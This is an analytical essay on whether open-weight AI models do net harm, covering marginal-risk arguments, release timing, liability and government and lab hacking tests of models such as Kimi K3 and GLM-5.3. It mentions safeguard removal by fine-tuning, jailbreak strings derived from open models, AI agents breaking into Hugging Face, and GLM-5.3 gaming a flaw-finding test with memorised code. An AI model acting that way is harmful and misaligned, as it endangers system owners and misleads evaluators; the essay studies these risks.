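# Are open-weight AI models harmful on net, and what would incidents prove?

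## What is being judged, and compared with what

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, monitors and can withdraw. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's strongest GPT models are closed. Developers in China, the United States and France now publish the weights of language models, and the best of these trail the closed leaders by a few months. Critics and supporters dispute whether publishing weights does more harm than good. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. One person may be judging a particular model and another a proposed law, and they may make different assumptions about what would have happened had the weights stayed private.

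### What a download permits

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training is the costly step, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so anyone with the finished weights avoids most of the expense. They can run the model unmonitored on their own machines, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), and share copies.

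They can also strip out its safeguards, the measures that stop misuse. A closed service combines refusals trained into the model, filters on what users send and receive, monitoring, and account bans. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model, and fine-tuning can remove those cheaply. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

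A developer cannot close a model again after opening it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer who later discovers a danger can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", though people use the two interchangeably. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can reproduce the model. OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, qualifies, but most well-known open models do not. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, looked at 16 notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Missing training data makes a model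 harder to audit but does very little to hinder someone who wants to misuse it.

Releases also come with licences of varying strictness. DeepSeek's lets people do nearly anything. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, asks companies that earn more than $20 million selling Kimi K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that many such terms have never come before a court. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite a licence forbidding it. A licence probably restrains companies with legal departments but seems unlikely to restrain criminals.

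Open-weight models are often hosted too. Almost any cloud provider can sell access to one, as Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) explains, and many users of Kimi or DeepSeek never download anything. If a criminal rents Kimi K3 from a cloud company, that company could keep logs and cut off the account. No such company is involved if the criminal runs K3 privately, but that takes serious equipment. The K3 files come to about 1.56 terabytes, Tom's Hardware reports, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips. Much smaller models exist, and some fit on one chip, but they are less capable.

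For many harmful tasks, the weights alone are not enough. To break into a network, a model also needs an agent framework, which is software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps towards a goal. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that fears about open-weight hacking tend to overlook both this software and the cost of computing. That criticism is fair, but these requirements only limit misuse of the strongest models to people with money or stolen computing power, which still includes organised crime and governments.

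### The models of 2026 and how far they trail

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and MiniMax's. American models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Amazon joined these American developers on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026) describes as a model for software engineering and agents. Mistral is the main French developer.

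The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate, in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, from 3 December. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the strongest American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, because the lag increases by a day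 every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out. Lags at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

These numbers probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put that model at least four months behind and more likely six, partly because it seemed to do better on benchmarks than it would in ordinary work. Epoch AI measures a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills alone. The lag is longer for someone with a single consumer graphics card than for someone with a data centre, up to a year according to an Epoch AI estimate from August 2025.

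People were arguing about open weights well before open models were this close behind closed ones. When OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, people mostly feared machine-written disinformation. Meta published LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, while GPT-4, a closed model, prompted worries about biological weapons. That October a White House order called for a study of models with widely available weights. DeepSeek-R1 drew a lot of attention in January 2025, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with it, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, and commentators began to ask what would happen when an open-weight model caught up. In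 July Kimi K3 came out, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) says these two events made the debate urgent. The White House considered banning Chinese open models, and more than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibition. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

### Four different judgements

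Net harm is total harm minus total benefit, both measured against a stated alternative. Someone who says open-weight models are harmful on net could be judging a single release (such as Kimi K3), all the models released so far, or the practice of releasing models, including future ones. They could also be recommending a law to restrict that practice.

An example with invented numbers shows how these judgments can differ. Suppose developers have made ten releases. Nine did 10 units of net good each, and the tenth enabled an attack and did 50 units of net harm. The tenth release was harmful, but the ten together did 40 units of net good. Suppose the next models are more capable, and one release in five will do as much harm as the tenth did, while the others do 10 units of good each. Each new release then has an expected loss of 10 units (expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied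 by its size, summed over the possible events) and an expected benefit of 8. The practice has become harmful even though its record is good. A national law against it might still be a mistake. If foreign developers publish equally strong models within weeks, attackers will use those, and the law will prevent very little while having drawbacks of its own.

Some people do hold such combinations of views. CSET observes that some who favour opening today's models may oppose opening future ones. In July 2026 thezvi wrote in *AI #178* that banning Chinese open models from the United States would not be a smart reaction. A week later, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi headed a section "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The two remarks are consistent because the first is about a particular ban and the second is about a kind of model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions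 On Open Weights* (2026), the author expects criminals to do real damage with open-weight models, but would still rather wait for that to happen than spend political effort on a ban now.

A poll of "supporters" and "opponents" of open weights would be less informative than it seems, because respondents may be judging past releases, the general practice of releasing weights, or a law about it. A good record is evidence about past releases. It is evidence about the practice only to the extent that future models resemble past ones. Judging a law also requires an argument about how developers and criminals would respond to it.

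### Three alternatives

If a fraudster uses Kimi K3 to write convincing emails to bank customers, how much of the damage counts against the model's release depends on what would have happened without the release.

If the alternative is that Moonshot never built K3, all of the extra fraud counts, and so does every useful program that anyone wrote with K3. If the alternative is the same model kept closed, the fraud counts only where Moonshot's filters and account bans would have stopped it. Likewise, the only benefits that count are those that require open weights: hospitals can keep patient data in-house, researchers can study the model's internals, and customers pay less because several companies compete to host it. If the alternative is the same model opened later, the comparison depends on what happens during the delay, including whatever defenders could have done with the extra time.

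Developers already delay opening their models, though only briefly. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Twelve days leaves little time to fix problems, but a developer could choose to wait six months. Because release can't be undone, waiting keeps both options available. This favours delay only if the chance to learn something in those months is worth more than the benefits lost, and the answer will differ between a model that writes better code and one that might help to design a pathogen.

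The second comparison, with closed models and older tools, is used to judge marginal risk, which is the risk an open-weight release adds beyond what those already allow. Researchers often measure it through uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. They also need to specify the baseline, since a novice without the model could be using a search engine or last month's open-weight model.

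That last baseline can hide the combined harm of several releases. If five open-weight models are about equally strong and one is removed, criminals can switch to the other four, so each release, judged alone, adds almost no harm. Yet removing all five could make a large difference. The same problem arises over time when each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that a series of ever more permissive baselines can slowly raise tolerance for harm. Existing models are a reasonable baseline for judging one release, but not for judging all open-weight models together, because the baseline would then include the models being judged.

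### Blast radius, and what "hypothetical" means

Harms also differ in blast radius, which is how many people or systems an incident can damage before someone contains it. When a criminal breaks into one company, the victims are usually that company, its customers and perhaps its suppliers. Staff can disconnect the servers and restore the backups, and other firms can learn from the attack. A pandemic can keep spreading because each infected person can infect others, including people in countries that had nothing to do with the release. Deaths that occur before a vaccine arrives can't be reversed.

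The distinction between harms that scale and harms that don't only partly matches the one between biology and computing. Astral Codex Ten notes that most classic bioterrorism agents, such as anthrax, do not scale, while a flaw in software that thousands of companies share can turn one hack into thousands. The distinction still matters when interpreting past incidents, because a hundred small break-ins give a fair idea of what the next small break-in will be like but almost no idea of how likely a pandemic is.

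This is also where the word "hypothetical" does the most damage, because people use it for three situations that call for different responses.

Calling a harm hypothetical sometimes means that nobody has ever seen it. A pandemic started with the help of an open-weight model is hypothetical in this sense. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and they warned against treating its absence as evidence of safety.

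Sometimes "harmful" means that researchers have produced the dangerous result in a test, though nobody has reported a criminal doing the same. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model has this ability, but whether anyone uses it to hurt people depends on who wants to, what else they could use and how quickly the fixes reach users.

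Sometimes harm has clearly happened, but nobody can trace it to openness. Attribution requires establishing which model was used in an incident, how the attacker got access to it, and whether it made a difference. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the run of critical software flaws that came to light in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But when a flaw is disclosed, it is usually unclear whether an open-weight model, a closed model or a person found it. The break-in at Hugging Face is easier to attribute, and it was not a misuse of open weights, since the agents ran on models that OpenAI was using internally. It still made the debate about open weights more heated.

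The word does not fit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes in any of these senses. The same Interconnects article that calls the alarm over Mythos misguided concedes that open-weight image models are well past a first red line, because people readily use them to make these deepfakes.

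## Arguments about how to weigh harm against benefit

Since 2024, much of the dispute over open weights has been about marginal risk and how to measure it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a six-step procedure for assessing it. The paper's 25 authors came mostly from universities and civil society groups, with a few from companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

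### Six steps, and one threat taken through them

In this procedure, the analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm happens without open models, lists the existing defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to the harm those defences fail to stop. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the answer.

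One of the paper's examples is the automated search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Attackers, who range from lone hackers to governments, had tools for this long before language models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one, so companies layer their defences, run the same search tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.

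On the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. They had seen dark-web advertisements for such tools but couldn't tell which models the sellers used. When they showed faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open-weight Llama 2, both spotted the flaw. Monitoring a closed model would not necessarily help, because a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a security engineer or a criminal. Defenders were already using language models to extend their own searches, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low.

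That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. The last assumption looks weaker in 2026. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Such attacks exploit the delay between when a fix is written and when it reaches people's computers, and giving defenders better tools for finding bugs doesn't remove that delay.

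The same six-step analysis reached the opposite conclusion for nonconsensual sexual images, finding considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, people without expertise could then use the fine-tuned models, and the models already in circulation ran on a laptop or a phone.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also graded seven earlier studies, one for each of seven threats, and found all of them incomplete except a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Four of the six incomplete studies, on tailored scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study did not compare a model's answers with what a person could find online, or consider that people can trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards.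 The disinformation study showed that propaganda had become cheaper to write, but distributing it probably costs more than writing it. The paper concluded that the incomplete studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

This evidence is from early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and we can infer little from it about Kimi K3. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear, but its source for this is Kapoor and colleagues' paper, so it adds less new evidence than it appears to.

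### A baseline that moves

Critics of marginal risk object mainly to the baseline. If each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point over the models already available, a developer who compares each release with last month's models sees an increase of only one point every time. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points, but nobody has had to defend the total increase. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing new open releases with earlier ones as a slippery slope, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

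In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this comparison used a baseline that keeps changing.

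*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that a developer can satisfy any limit on the risk added by each release by making the releases smaller, and that total risk grows faster when ten companies are releasing models at once. A limit on the total increase per year across all developers would be harder to evade.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, contain some form of comparison with rivals. The reasoning is that a company can relax its safeguards without raising total risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues reply that, for deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both.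 They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. Accidents such as bad medical advice also increase with the number of users, whatever rivals do.

Withholding one model may achieve little while close substitutes exist, even though the total risk can be intolerable. A commenter on the newsletter essay illustrated this with invented numbers about systems powerful enough to kill everyone. In the example, each developer has an 80% chance of building one, and there is a 90% chance that the first to be built is unsafe. The chance of disaster is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. That small addition is the relevant figure for a developer deciding alone, but governments or companies that could agree to stop together have reason to consider the total.

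The increases in risk also need not accumulate. If banks patch faster and laboratories screen DNA orders more carefully, a stronger model may add no more risk than a weaker one did before. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its rule for release. A model is too dangerous when its abilities, the range of people who might misuse it and the settings in which they could run it together exceed society's capacity to absorb harm, so the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later. The framework concedes that small increases can compound across releases, and it asks developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Z.ai staff co-wrote it, so the concession comes partly from a company that gains from publishing weights. But developers would be reviewing themselves, and the argument from better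 defences is reliable only if somebody checks that defences are improving. Adding a fixed year as a second baseline would at least show the cumulative effect of the releases.

Benefits, like harms, should be measured against what other available models already provide. If a fraudster's use of Kimi K3 hardly counts as a harm because GLM-5.3 would have served as well, then a hospital's use of K3 hardly counts as a benefit for the same reason. A supporter who weighs the total benefit of open models against the marginal harm of one release will nearly always favour releasing it, and a critic who weighs total harm against marginal benefit will nearly always oppose it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure omits both the benefits of release and the downsides of not releasing. They also called the economic benefits largely undocumented, since companies may choose an open model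 for its quality rather than its openness. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing added risk against added benefit, which is the consistent approach. Added risk and added benefit can still differ in size. A new model might write code only slightly better than its rivals and yet be the first that can help with a dangerous step in biology.

### Where the analogy with software breaks down

Many supporters of open weights base their case on open-source software, which runs much of the internet. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepted that openness had done far more good than harm for most software, and for most AI up to then. It argued that some highly capable models likely to arrive soon could be an exception, because they might help people cause mass physical harm or disrupt essential services. It recommended that developers not open-source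 such models, "at least not initially".

Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does. They argue that openness works for software because attackers would probably find many of the flaws anyway, a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Models differ on all three counts. Publishing the weights gives attackers much that they could not easily have got otherwise. Developers understand too little of what happens inside a model to trace the cause of bad behaviour reliably, so their fixes tend to be partial. Users who want what a fix forbids have good reason to keep the old version. Openness can also weaken closed models. Researchers used open models to develop strings of characters that made GPT-4 and Claude obey harmful requests.

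The argument is more convincing about flaws in the model itself than about flaws a model finds elsewhere. If an open-weight model can find a hole in a web browser, the browser's developers can run the same model and send users a fix in an ordinary update, so the software analogy partly holds for that use. The analogy is much weaker for biology, because nobody can patch human immune systems the way developers patch software.

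Kapoor and colleagues graded seven studies, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks, and found no evidence in it that open models had contributed to any incident. That is a fair criticism of a claim about 2023, but Seger and colleagues were mostly worried about models that did not exist yet. The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, meaning whether critics should have to show added harm before anyone restricts a release or developers should have to show safety before they publish. Evidence about current models does not establish either for future models.

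Seger and colleagues also proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness, including gradual release, special access for researchers and auditors, and rewards for people who report safety problems. If vetted access gives researchers most of what they need, the marginal benefit of full openness is smaller. This argument is stronger for an auditor than for a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company.

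### The value of waiting

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once released, so keeping the model closed for now can be the right decision even when the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harms.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of net good and a 10% chance of doing 60 units of net harm. Publishing its weights now has an expected value of 3 units, which is better than never publishing them. But if six months of testing would reveal which kind of model it is, and the delay would lose 2 units of benefit if the model is harmless, waiting has an expected value of 7.2 units, because the developer would never publish the harmful model. If the developer could instead launch the model as a closed service and, should it prove harmful, shut it down after 6 units of harm, launching immediately would have an expected value of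 8.4 units and would be better than waiting.

Waiting has this advantage only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. It loses much of the advantage if another developer publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, which is a serious problem when several companies are only weeks apart.

Some developers have released models in stages. OpenAI published GPT-2 in increasing sizes between February and November 2019 and found no evidence of misuse during the rollout. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that supporters of openness also have a reason to be patient, because one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

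In practice the asymmetry is a little smaller. Hosting sites can remove a model, which the 2026 safety report describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though determined people will find copies elsewhere. Closed weights can also leak, as those of the first LLaMA did within about a week of Meta releasing them to approved researchers. An old open model also matters less once criminals have something better, though this is little reassurance if the replacement is also open.

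### Would broad access help defenders more than attackers?

In July 2026 this became a public argument between companies. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter against prohibition, appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 235 by 2 August. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies could. They also warn that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure.

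Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a company statement. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines.

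The signatories are right that defenders need strong models, but that doesn't show they need open ones. Defenders can buy access to closed models, which are usually stronger. The case for open weights must be that closed access costs too much, that the supplier may refuse legitimate security work or withdraw the service, or that the defender cannot send its data outside. Only some defenders face these problems. The claim that many teams will find more flaws is plausible for software, but finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. The break-in at Hugging Face, itself a signatory, gives some support to the warning about closed models, since OpenAI had kept the weights of the models involved private.

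Amodei argues that biological defence is slow and that a model could supply what an attacker lacks. The first claim is easier to accept, because a vaccine would still need trials, factories and people to deliver it even if every laboratory had an open-weight model. Early evidence cast doubt on the second claim. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, and they noted that information may not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies were much weaker than today's.

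Both sides may be right, but about different harms. On balance, broad access could help defenders in computing, where they can deploy a fix in days, and attackers in biology. A general-purpose model brings both effects unless its developer can remove the dangerous biology and leave the rest. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question before release. Tests can show whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast hospitals or software companies would respond, which tests can't measure.

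All the main parties have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and thezvi attributes its chief executive's support for open models partly to commercial interest. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, Meta and Mistral publish open models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Several other signatories build products on models and want those models to be cheap. OpenAI, which signed late, is a less obvious supporter because cheap open models compete with its main products. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised access in general terms but did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* (2026) points out that most big developers keep the weights of their best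 models private.

Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open competitors became weaker or slower to appear. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his aim. He supports tighter controls on chips for China and action against Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models, and these measures would also hold back the makers of Kimi and GLM. Even if every developer faced the same test, an open one that failed might have to withhold its weights, while a closed one could add monitoring. These commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence from people who don't sell models, chips or cloud services, though they don't disprove Amodei's point about vaccines or the signatories' point about dependence on a few suppliers.

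### Who bears the harm

A sum of harms and benefits also does not show who receives which. Suppose open weights save 100 million people $10 a year each and cost 10,000 people $20,000 a year each through fraud. The gain is $1 billion and the loss is $200 million, for a net benefit of $800 million a year. If the losers are a random selection of the people who benefit, this resembles many risks that people accept, such as driving. It is harder to defend if the losers are a different group. Someone whose classmates make sexual images of them may never have used the model, and they don't benefit when other people get cheaper software.

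Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This is possible with fraud, because a bank or a public fund can return the money. But money can't undo the circulation of sexual images or compensate the dead. Even fraud victims may not be compensated, because the criminal is often anonymous or penniless, and the millions of people who benefit from open-weight models have no legal duty to pay them.

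The developer is the remaining party who could be held responsible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone modifies an open-weight model. Seger and colleagues want governments to use liability law, among other tools. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of open models have little ability to monitor or prevent what others do with them, so a broad duty to control later use could be impossible to meet. That is true after a model is published, but the developer has full control when releasing it.

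A developer might also argue that the offender would have used another model anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. On that view, a developer may still owe the victims something even if its model's low marginal risk is a good reason to think that withholding it would have saved nobody.

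People harmed by a decision not to release a model are easier to overlook than people harmed by a release, because nobody can name them. According to the 2026 report, communities with few resources could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights, which let them adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Those communities may also have the weakest defences against fraud and a pandemic. According to the report, the balance depends partly on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. At present, the decision-maker is usually a company in China or the United States.

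## Controlled tests of dangerous capability and of safeguards

Much of the evidence that open-weight models are dangerous comes from tests that harm no one, such as having a model attack a copy of a company's network or asking it for help with a weapon. Most of the 2026 tests concern hacking, partly because it is easy to check whether the model got into a machine.

### How far behind on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of open-weight models' capability lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and uses two kinds of test.

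The first is a set of 70 tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight would normally need someone with ten or more years in security. Each model had five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

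In the second kind of test, a model tries to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One such network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

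AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at managing long tasks. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved, so the same money would pay for about 45 times as many tasks with V4-Pro. The lower price helps attackers most when they go after many weak targets, and less against a single well-defended one, where a model may fail at the same step on every attempt.

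AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3 did not repeat it when AISI tested the model in July with its American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

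K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is an attack that uses a flaw to run code of the attacker's choosing. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

The next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and completed tasks that K3 could not. Anthropic's researchers published their tests of it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview built 56. Chance could easily produce that difference. On a harder benchmark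 of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Anthropic also had security researchers work alongside the model. In one session, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit, which took 20 minutes of a researcher's time, eight hours of the model's, and $20.40. The researchers were professionals who knew which targets were promising and could probably tell when the model was making no useful progress,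 so the sessions are weak evidence of what a novice could do in 20 minutes.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, so an outside check is useful. CAISI's 17 September assessment largely supports Anthropic's findings. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari adds that the American models in this comparison included some that were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may therefore be less than four months behind the best model available to a criminal who would fail the vetting.

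Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also gave GLM-5.3 longer tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, each with several interdependent stages. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also from Irregular, reports that the model's predecessor was strongest on short, self-contained tasks. Closed models still seem well ahead at sustained attacks, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

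A separate Irregular test gives a reason to doubt some high scores. Researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Comparing a program with a remembered clean copy is a good way to find planted flaws, but it would not reveal flaws already in the original, which are the ones criminals look for. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects claims about any model's skill at finding flaws more than comparisons between open and closed models.

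Epoch AI's Firefox experiment came closest to a real attack because it targeted current versions of a widely used browser. The researchers told GLM-5.3 which version it was attacking and let it read the public code changes made since that version's release. The model picked out the security fixes and worked backwards from them to the flaws. It succeeded on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

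The six successes were not fully independent, because they all relied on the same unpublished flaw in Firefox. Browsers isolate the code that handles web pages from the rest of the computer, and GLM-5.3 found the flaw anew each time and used it to escape this isolation. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

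### Why the results differ

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven. Most of that difference probably comes from the date each counts back from. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They count back from October. Counting back from August, when GLM-5.3 came out, gives four to five months, close to CAISI's estimate. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

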